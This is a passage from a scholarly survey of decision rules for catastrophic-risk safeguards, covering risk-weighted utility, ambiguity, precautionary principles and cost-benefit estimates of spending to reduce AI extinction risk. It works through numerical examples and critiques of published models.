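Pettigrew supports the stronger version of the third premise with a case about eight hikers roped together. Their leader can't consult them before a dangerous climb. They agree about the odds and about how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back even though the other five would go on. He doesn't go as far as Buchak, since he thinks a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious shouldn't determine what others do for them.

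Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a better explanation is that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without knowing how cautious the patient is. They see little reason for anyone to adopt other people's risk attitudes, except as a legal proxy or elected representative. That exception seems important for safeguards because governments often choose them, although nobody has elected those governments to represent future generations.

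Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes counts against Pettigrew's method. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the usual preferences in Allais's puzzle. One policy gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, while another gives them A and D. Both people prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies produce the same prizes and can differ only in who gets which prize, so someone who cares only about total welfare has no reason to prefer either.

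Respecting the two people seems to require the first policy. To reach that conclusion, a decision-maker has to work out each person's risk-weighted value first and then combine those values. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome first and then applies a shared attitude to risk to the totals. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), Nebel raises a related objection to Buchak's own method, arguing that it can go against everyone's preferences and even choose distributions that are certain to be worse.

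Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that only the choice of risk attitude has to be justifiable to the people affected, not the final decision. Utilitarianism specifies which outcomes are best, but if several attitudes to risk are rational, it doesn't specify which one to use. He compares this to deciding for two people who reasonably disagree about whether the stock market will rise. The decider has to use some probability, and could look for one both people would accept, without changing any view about what is valuable.

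Mogensen is unconvinced, arguing that if only good outcomes matter morally and several attitudes are equally suitable for pursuing them, nothing requires a person to use the attitudes of those affected. That requirement has to come from respect for people, and he thinks any plausible form of respect would also favour the policy that Afryea and Beom-seok both want. This seems only partly right to me. A utilitarian could still use a shared attitude to break ties among rational ones, but Pettigrew needs doing so to be morally required.

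Mogensen's preferred method also fails when a choice affects who will exist. A person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they never live, so the method can't assign them a risk-weighted value. One could instead calculate each person's value assuming a particular population exists, then apply risk-weighting again across the possible populations. But in one of Mogensen's examples, adding a person with a life worth living lowers the total value from 6.67 to 4.56, only because it changes which outcomes have the same population. He knows of no method that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies.

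Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a similar problem in a choice between two possible children. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. A different child born ten years later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parents have, they should have made the other choice, because the first child's attitude to risk favours waiting and the second child's favours the gamble.

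Pettigrew suggests that people should at least avoid a risk if every population that might exist would reject it. This helps only if all of them would be cautious enough, and nobody knows whether people who may live a billion years from now would be. None of these objections affects the weaker version of the argument, in which risk-averse people use their own attitude to risk.

### Whether extinction is the cautious choice

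The fourth premise depends heavily on Pettigrew's numbers. He finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction if the exponent is at least 1.5. But his happy future is in the best 0.001% of cases, where risk-weighting reduces weights the most. If the long happy future had a 10% chance and the long miserable one a 0.1% chance, the happy one would still be a hundred times as likely, but hastening extinction would rank first only at exponents above about 3, which is beyond Buchak's limit.

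The chance of the miserable future matters just as much. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, no reasonable degree of risk aversion would favour extinction in Pettigrew's model, because preventing extinction mostly leads to a middling future and that gain would outweigh the extra risk of misery. Pettigrew also allows that art, science and other achievements might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. Tripling the value of the happy future is enough to restore the usual order at an exponent of 1.5, but at 1.6 it takes about a ninefold increase.

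Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical objection is that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future than extinction, such as working directly against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a middling or happy one than to shift it to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since a voluntary movement would need everyone to take part. Violent attempts could leave survivors in a worse world and so make a long miserable future more likely.

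Pettigrew considers donations that also improve the future if humanity survives, and assumes both charities do this equally well. At an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction soon becomes the better choice as the improvement grows, but at an exponent of 2, hastening extinction remains better even when the improvement is large. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a donor could put all the money into improving the future and none into changing the chance of extinction.

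The same option exists for the safeguard in the running example. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and *t* = 1, a free safeguard is worth 0.9405, slightly less than having none. If a redesign turned the 1% chance of tyranny into a 1% chance of extinction, the safeguard's value would rise to 0.9604. If it turned that chance of tyranny into a chance of a good future instead, the value would rise to 0.9801, and the gain would be about twice as large.

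## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Risk-weighting changes how much a 1% chance of tyranny counts, but a person still has to know that the chance is 1%, and for most safeguards nobody knows the probability. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity, as distinct from ordinary risk, where people know the probabilities but not the outcome.

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg published a puzzle that shows how people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and they would also rather bet on black from the first. No single probability fits both choices, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn.

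*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is risk aversion of the kind Buchak defends, which makes sense even when the probabilities are known. The other is ambiguity aversion, the idea that people who can't settle on precise probabilities should decide as if the unfavourable ones were correct. The degree of ignorance may also matter. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson distinguishes between having numerical probabilities, knowing only which events are more likely than others, and not knowing even that.

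### When the calculation might be wrong

Some risks look too small to worry about because an expert has calculated them. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

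$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

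One in a thousand is not a pessimistic error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Errors can enter at three levels:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
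- **Model:** the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Particle colliders are the main test case. Some people feared that a collider could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk below two in a billion per year, mainly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and the stars have survived. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

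The collider's original safety argument overstated how strongly the Earth's survival counts as evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this mistake after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

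*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Human reasoning is probably not reliable enough to support such a number. Ord and colleagues prefer the approach in Mangano's paper with Steven Giddings, which gives no probability but offers further arguments in case the first one fails. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done any damage. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one in a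 thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Allowing for error will nearly always raise an estimate as low as one in a billion, because even if the true risk is lower, it can't be lower by much. Ord and colleagues also allow for error in their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure needed no adjustment, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

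The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance is also one in a billion, because the feared event was never plausible, the total stays at one in a billion. If it is one in ten, the total is one in ten thousand. Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what value to use. Their formula shows that a tiny calculated risk can't be taken at face value, but the estimate it gives instead is very imprecise.

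They also think that the correction matters little when the estimate is moderately high. That holds for physics, where the chance of a flawed argument may be one in a thousand, but not for politics. Suppose the argument behind the 1% chance of tyranny in the running example has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and that the chance of tyranny is 20% if it is. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The safeguard would raise the chance of tyranny by more than it lowers the chance of extinction, and a person who maximizes expected value should reject it even at *t* = 0.

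### Judging by the least favourable probabilities

A person can work with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Under maxmin expected utility, they calculate each option's expected utility for every set of probabilities they take seriously, then choose the option whose lowest result is highest. This fits the preference for Ellsberg's first urn, since a bet on either colour from the second might have a very low chance of winning.

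To see what the rule does to the running example, suppose that the chance of extinction without the safeguard is somewhere between 0.5% and 10%. The safeguard removes two thirds of it, as before, and adds a chance of permanent tyranny between 0.1% and 5%. Without the safeguard, the least favourable chance of extinction is 10%, which gives an expected value of 0.90. With it, the least favourable case combines a 10% threat with a 5% chance of tyranny. Extinction then has a chance of 3.33% and a good future 91.67%, so the expected value is

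$$0.9167 - 0.05t - c.$$

If the safeguard costs nothing, it passes only when *t* is below one third. With the original numbers, the limit was 1. The table shows the limit for each combination of extremes.

| Threat without the safeguard | Added chance of tyranny | A free safeguard is worth having if *t* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.33 |
| 0.5% | 5% | −0.93 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 65.7 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.33 |

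The second row means that the tyranny would have to be almost as good as the good future. Somebody who accepts these ranges can therefore find probabilities within them to support nearly any verdict. Maxmin expected utility selects the last row. Combining that rule with risk aversion changes little, since with *r*(*p*) = *p*² the limit falls only from 0.33 to 0.31.

Maxmin expected utility has the awkward feature of using only one end of each range. If new evidence raised the lowest estimate of the threat from 0.5% to 9% and left the highest at 10%, the case for protection would be much stronger, but the limit would stay at one third. By contrast, a small change at the upper end of a range can reverse the decision. If the highest chance of tyranny that people take seriously rises from 5% to 7%, they should refuse the safeguard even when tyranny is no worse than extinction.

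An alternative is minimax regret. An option's regret, for given probabilities, is how far its expected value falls short of the best option's. The person chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The safeguard's regret is largest, at 0.0467 + 0.05*t*, when the threat is 0.5% and the chance of tyranny is 5%. The regret of going without is largest, at 0.0657 − 0.001*t*, when the threat is 10% and the chance of tyranny is 0.1%. A free safeguard is then acceptable if *t* is below about 0.37. If the threat turns out to be at least 9%, the limit rises to 1.48, which seems a much more sensible reaction.

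Taking the midpoint of each range and maximizing expected value gives these same limits. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a similar result in medicine. A doctor who knows only that a patient's chance of illness lies within some range, and who minimizes the maximum regret, should treat aggressively if the midpoint of that range is above the probability at which treating and watching are equally good.

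So minimax regret may not give very different advice from making a best guess. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, thinks rational people have to use their best estimates anyway, even when probabilities are hard to assess. A defender of ranges can reply that the midpoint of a range is no better supported than any other point, but the same is true of the endpoints.

Dominitz and Manski object to the sharp line between possibilities that count fully and those that don't count at all. They would let a person give each possibility a weight from 0 to 1, and unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1. Multiplying regrets by these weights works reasonably well, but multiplying values by them and then choosing the option with the best minimum can go badly wrong. In the running example, the expected values are positive, so a possibility considered impossible,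 with a weight of zero, has a weighted value of zero, which is lower than all the others. Every option then has the same minimum, and the rule can't choose between them.

The weights matter a great deal, however. If we consider only the four combinations in the table and give half weight to the two with a 5% chance of tyranny, minimax regret allows a free safeguard for *t* up to about 1.63 instead of 0.37. Dominitz and Manski leave the weights to the judgment of the person deciding, so people who disagreed about the range will probably disagree about the weights too.

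### Robust satisficing

In robust satisficing, a decision maker starts with a best guess at the probabilities and a minimum acceptable result. They work out how wrong the guess could be before each option falls below that minimum, then choose the option that stays acceptable under the largest error. They don't need to know the limits of the range of reasonable probabilities.

This example uses the original numbers, a free safeguard and *t* = 0. The chance of tyranny is harder to estimate than the threat, so we assume that whenever the threat could be 10% higher than the best guess, the chance of tyranny could be 50% higher.

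| Lowest acceptable expected value | Error in the threat that going without can withstand | Error in the threat that the safeguard can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.965 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.96 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 50% |

A person with a demanding standard should choose the safeguard, because going without it barely meets the standard even if the best guess is right. A person with a more relaxed standard should go without it, because the very uncertain risk of tyranny is then the more likely reason to fall short. It seems odd that a lower standard should lead someone to give up protection against extinction. The method is more useful when the standard comes from elsewhere, such as a legal limit on risk, than when a person has to invent one for the future of humanity.

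### Precaution and paralysis

Governments often deal with unknown probabilities by appealing to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The 1992 climate convention, cited by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), is a good example of the weak form. Under the convention, countries shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage, although these precautions should be cost-effective. In the strong form, as Buchak states it, uncertainty is itself a reason to act, so if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it.

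The weak form rules out rejecting the safeguard in the running example just because the threat of extinction is unproven. It also rules out dismissing the danger of tyranny just because that is unproven, so it doesn't help anyone choose between the two dangers.

The strong form has the opposite problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this form forbids every option, because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create some risk of serious harm. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. The running example fits this objection almost perfectly, because strong precaution forbids both going without the safeguard, which leaves a 3% chance of extinction, and using it, which creates a 1% chance of permanent tyranny.

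Defenders of the precautionary principle can try to exclude far-fetched harms. In a story by the philosopher Neil Manson, cuts in carbon emissions cause a worldwide depression, then militarist regimes, then nuclear war. Rendall replies that probabilities still matter as long as the losses are finite, and that permanent impoverishment is much more likely to come from high emissions than from cutting them. For most actions, the remote risks of acting and of abstaining cancel out, as in the reply to Pascal's mugger, and Ord and colleagues say the same about dropping a pencil. Rendall would therefore apply strict precaution only to a few apocalyptic risks with a well-understood cause, such as runaway climate change and thermonuclear war. Hopster finds that scholars of the principle agree at least that precaution needs a realistic threat.

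That deals with pencils and probably with Manson's story, but it doesn't help when a safeguard's own failure is a realistic threat. Rendall adopts the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule of giving prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss, but here there is a prophecy of doom on each side. Comparing their probabilities and sizes would settle the matter, but people turned to the precautionary principle to avoid making that comparison.

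### Versions that avoid the paralysis

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. It avoids the paralysis by ranking the disasters. When *t* is above 0, tyranny is worse than extinction, so anyone who follows maximin must refuse the safeguard in the running example, even if it is free, cuts the chance of extinction from 97% to 1%, and has only a one in a trillion chance of leading to tyranny.

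The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agrees that maximin is unreasonable as a general rule. His core precautionary principle, from 2006, permits it only under conditions that he takes from John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options they reject have unacceptable outcomes.

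Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count. The conditions fit some environmental choices fairly well. For example, if the worst result of cutting emissions is slower growth in rich countries, people may be willing to give up the extra wealth to avoid a disaster.

Gardiner's conditions don't fit the running example. The first fails for the original numbers, although it might hold when people know only the ranges. The second fails in either case, because maximin guarantees nothing better than extinction, and people care enormously about getting a good future instead. The third gives no reason to prefer either option, since both can end in an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner's principle avoids paralysis only because it doesn't apply when every option could be catastrophic. *There is no core to precaution* argues more broadly that no single decision rule can capture the many ways people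 take precautions.

Daniel Steel, another defender of the principle, replies to Sunstein with a two-part requirement of proportionality. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also recommend against it. Among consistent precautions, people should choose the one that costs least.

A version that requires action against every plausible route to a permanent catastrophe is inconsistent here, since it requires people both to adopt the safeguard and to avoid it. They could instead count only catastrophes with a chance of at least 2%. That includes extinction but not tyranny, so they would adopt the safeguard however bad the tyranny would be. Or they could count only outcomes worse than extinction, and then they would have to reject the safeguard for any *t* above 0. Both of these versions are consistent, so people would need some other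 reason to choose between them.

Proportionality seems more useful when there are other safeguards to consider. Suppose a weaker one removes only a third of the threat but has no plausible route to tyranny. It leaves a 2% chance of extinction and has an expected value of 0.98, compared with 0.98 − 0.01*t* for the original. The consistency requirement favours the weaker safeguard, and so does expected value if *t* is above 0. But if the weaker safeguard removed only a tenth of the threat, its expected value would be 0.973, and following the consistency requirement would be a mistake for any *t* below 0.7.

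The precautionary principle also faces a more formal difficulty, because people regularly accept some extra risk of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions of the principle, treated as decision rules, are hard to reconcile with any such trade-offs. Someone can take this as a sign that the principle is irrational, or reject one of the conditions in the proof. If they reject all trade-offs, though, they must give up any amount of ordinary benefit for the slightest reduction in catastrophic risk, which is close to the negative fanaticism that Russell defines.

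### Unpleasant surprises

Another defence of precaution is that a risk analysis can leave out risks nobody has identified. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who imagine a choice between one option with well-understood consequences and another that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will make the second option look better than it is. Precaution then means leaning towards the better-understood option.

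Dominitz and Manski make this precise by adding a possibility, "none of the above", with its own weight and with limits on how much better or worse each option could be. In the running example at *t* = 0.5, the known outcomes favour a free safeguard by 0.5% of the value of a good future. Suppose a person gives the unknown possibility a weight of 6% and thinks that the safeguard would then be worse than no safeguard by 10% to 50% of that value. The unknown possibility counts against the safeguard by at least 0.6%, which outweighs the 0.5% in its favour, so they should reject it. If the safeguard might instead be anything from 10% better to 50% worse, the calculation does not rank the two options.

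The argument therefore needs a reason to expect worse surprises from one option than from the other. Asteroid deflection provides one, because astronomers understand impacts far better than anyone understands the misuse of deflection technology. But many other threats are at least as poorly understood as the safeguards against them. For example, the outcome of doing nothing about a dangerous new technology is also hard to predict, because the technology will change the world whether or not anyone regulates it.

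### Minimizing the chance of any disaster

The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that neither expected utility nor maximin worked well for nuclear deterrence, which he saw as a choice between a smaller risk of a graver disaster and a larger risk of a lesser one. In 1980 he proposed that people facing such a choice should minimize the probability that any disaster happens.

In the running example, the chance of disaster is 3% without the safeguard and 2% with it, so someone who follows Kavka's rule accepts the safeguard. Someone who follows maximin rejects it whenever *t* is above 0. They disagree about how much it matters that one disaster is worse than another. A follower of Kavka's rule gives the difference no weight and treats tyranny as if *t* were 0, while a follower of maximin gives it so much weight that no reduction in the chance of extinction can make up for any chance of something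 slightly worse.

Kavka meant his rule only for people who can rank the outcomes and their likelihoods but can't put reliable numbers on them. The disasters must all be unacceptable and of roughly the same order of magnitude, and the differences between ordinary outcomes must be small by comparison. The chances of disaster must also be more than negligible.

Kavka's rule depends mostly on its condition about magnitude, which seems too loose. Expected value favours the safeguard only below *t* = 1, the point at which tyranny is twice as great a loss as extinction, measured from a good future. A disaster three times as bad as another is still of roughly the same order of magnitude, but at that ratio Kavka's rule and expected value give opposite answers. The rule is safest when a safeguard prevents many more disasters than it causes. If the safeguard removed two percentage points of extinction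 risk and added only a tenth of a point of tyranny risk, expected value would favour it for any *t* below 19, so people could choose it while quite unsure how bad tyranny would be.

McMahan takes nearly the opposite approach in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986). He would reduce the chance of the worse disaster even if this made the lesser one more likely, as long as the increase wasn't significantly larger than the reduction. If tyranny is the worse disaster, going without the safeguard lowers the chance of tyranny by one percentage point and raises the chance of extinction by two. Whether two is "significantly larger" than one presumably depends on how much worse tyranny is, so applying his principle also requires at least a rough value for *t*.

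Kavka's rule requires less information than expected value but more than people may have. In the version of the example with ranges, if the threat is 10% and the chance of tyranny is 0.1%, the safeguard cuts the total chance of disaster from 10% to about 3.4%. If the threat is 0.5% and the chance of tyranny is 5%, the safeguard raises the total from 0.5% to about 5.2%. Someone who can't say which case is closer to the truth doesn't know which option makes disaster less likely, and so can't apply the rule.

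## What prevention is worth in cost-benefit terms

If we can estimate how much a safeguard lowers a risk, we can also estimate what that reduction is worth to people alive now. Governments already do this when they decide how much to spend on road safety or clean air, without needing a view about distant generations. By the same standards, even a small reduction in a risk that threatens everyone at once can be worth a great deal.

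### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for a measure that saves one of them on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It measures how people trade money against small changes in risk, not what they would pay to avoid certain death.

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same value to the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But the $10 million covers the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so people could spread the payment out. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20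 years, Jones thinks spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000, or about 35% of a year's GDP per person. The comparison suggests that a rich society will accept large losses once a risk of this size seems real. Jones admits that it doesn't show 4% was the right amount. Most of the people who died were also old and had fewer years to lose.

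### How well the money works

The $100,000 is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should actually spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on. After people have spent *Y* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

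$$0.5\% + 0.5\% \times 0.5^{Y}.$$

Jones finds that even if people place no value on future generations, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the recommended annual spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP (if money can remove only a fifth of the risk) to 29.5% (if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one). Jones also runs ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. The recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations and is zero in a third of them.

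These amounts seem much too high, even by Jones's own value of life. Spending 1.58 years' worth of GDP costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of the whole ten-year period, which makes spending look ten times cheaper than it is. With both in years, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety in his main case, so the best amount to spend would be nothing.

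Jones's method can still justify large spending if the money reduces risk more effectively than he assumes. If a tenth of a year's GDP were enough to remove half of the removable risk, the same calculation with consistent units would put optimal spending at about 2% of GDP a year for ten years. More simply, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Jones has no data on whether any real programme could do that, so he tries a wide range of assumptions.

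### A planner facing risky AI

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who makes humanity's choices about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans. In their model, if AI never takes over the important decisions, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If it takes over and its goals fit human welfare, consumption grows by between 5% and 40% a year, with 30% as the main case. If it takes over and its goals don't fit, everyone dies, either at once or later.

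The planner discounts future welfare at between 0.2% and 5% a year. At the main rate of 3%, welfare a hundred years from now counts for 5% as much as welfare today, so distant generations hardly affect the planner's choice. A cautious planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

The results depend mostly on *h*, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's formula. Growiec and Prettner shift the formula so that utility is zero both at bare subsistence and after death, which rules out the infinite losses of the dismal theorem. Utility then has a ceiling only when *h* is above 1, in which case even extreme wealth adds a limited amount. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept for 30% growth, at a 3% discount rate.

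| *h* | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At *h* = 0.7, the discounted value of the AI-driven future is infinite, so the planner would accept almost any risk to reach it. Growiec and Prettner think values of *h* above 1 are more realistic, and conclude that the planner should then refuse to build transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

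The very low figures also depend on how far above subsistence people live today. The published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At *h* = 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so growth could add almost nothing. If consumption were 50 times subsistence, as for someone who spends $56,000 a year and could barely survive on $1,100, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

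Growiec and Prettner use only *h* = 1 to calculate what the planner would pay for safety, because a more cautious planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly all consumption. They consider a 1% chance that AI kills everyone immediately and, if humanity survives that, another 1% chance that it kills everyone after 50 years. In the main case, the planner would give up 25% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks. The amount is at least 12% for every growth and discount rate they try. It rises to 87.5% if the chance of immediate extinction is 10%.

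These amounts are so large because the planner could lose both today's standard of living and all the growth to come. At *h* = 1, utility is the natural logarithm of consumption. Today's standard of living is then worth ln(47,000), or about 10.8, and discounted growth adds 0.30/0.03 = 10. A 1% chance of losing everything immediately lowers expected utility by about 0.208, which is as bad as losing a fraction

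$$1 - e^{-0.208} \approx 19\%$$

of consumption every year. The delayed risk raises this to 25%. If consumption is only 50 times subsistence, the price of avoiding the immediate risk falls from 19% to 13%, so this result is much less sensitive to the subsistence level than the acceptable risks in the table are.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. However, the planner in their model pays to remove the risk completely, and the model doesn't include what research or regulation could achieve. A willingness to pay 25% of consumption for perfect safety doesn't justify spending 25%, or even 1%, on measures that might not work.

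### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake to avert every catastrophe whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test. People who would pay a quarter of their consumption to avoid one danger can't pay that much to avoid each of five.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each will halve consumption. Averting either one requires giving up 35% of consumption both now and at that date. Consumption is 1 today, there is no discounting, and *h* is 2, so welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption.

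| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, so either seems worth averting at a price of 35%. But averting both at that price is worse than averting one, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer, and giving up another 35% then hurts them more. Society would pay at most 60% to avert both, so someone who has already given up 40% would give up at most another third of what remains, which is less than the 35% price.

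The best single project may not belong in the best combination of projects. In one example, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption, and society would pay up to half. Averting each of the other two costs a fifth, and society would pay up to three eighths. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. But the best plan overall is to avert the other two and accept the first. So governments can't simply rank projects by their individual value and work down the list.

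Martin and Pindyck also use rough estimates for seven catastrophes, each of which would be worth averting if considered alone in a cost-benefit test. At *h* = 2, society should avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. At *h* = 4, it should also avert the climate catastrophe, which is rare but very severe, and should no longer avert bioterrorism or storms. At *h* = 1, the projects don't conflict, so society can judge each catastrophe separately. The conflict also hardly matters when all the projects together are small compared with the economy.

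Extinction doesn't fit this model well, because in the model people survive every catastrophe and can suffer the same kind again. Suppose two independent threats each have a 50% chance of ending humanity. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%. The second safeguard adds twice as much to the chance of survival as the first, because the first threat can no longer kill everyone anyway. Paying for one safeguard against extinction still leaves less money for the next, but it can also make the next more valuable.

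### Whether danger makes people impatient

The remaining dangers can also affect how much people care about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

Suppose that each year a person has a chance *m* of dying and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), the chance of being alive to enjoy it. If births replace deaths, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves multiplies it by 1 − *M* instead, because their children can enjoy what they saved if they die, but nobody can if humanity goes extinct.

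If people raise their estimate of *M* from 0.1% to 1% a year, a benefit due in 50 years loses about 36% of its value to them, so they will be less willing to pay for anything with a distant reward. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why societies neglect catastrophic risks, and they worry that greater danger would reduce investment, which would increase the danger further. They derive this from a model, though, and have no evidence that people who learn about extinction risks actually become more impatient.

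They also make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk of extinction, because those people can then expect a longer future and will discount it less. This exception seems to cover most of the relevant cases, since the purpose of a safeguard is to lower the risk. A person who fears an asteroid next year has little reason to save for retirement but a very good reason to pay for deflecting the asteroid. The argument for discounting works better for the dangers that a safeguard leaves in place, since surviving the asteroid is worth less if another threat is likely to end humanity soon afterwards.

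### Persistent risk and the hope of a safer era

Thorstad develops the same point over much longer periods in *High risk, low reward*. The simplest model keeps the constant risk per century from the earlier calculation with Bostrom's figures. If every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers it by *fr*, so the cut is worth

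$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the level of risk cancels out. Lowering the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth a hundred times less when *r* is 20% than when it is 0.2%. People who think the danger is very high therefore have less reason to expect enormous benefits from reducing it this century.

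The problem remains even if each century is better than the last. If value grows linearly from century to century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of the present century's value when the risk is 20%, but 50 times that value when the risk is 0.2%.

The natural reply is the time of perils hypothesis, often attributed to Sagan, that humanity is in a dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets through. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

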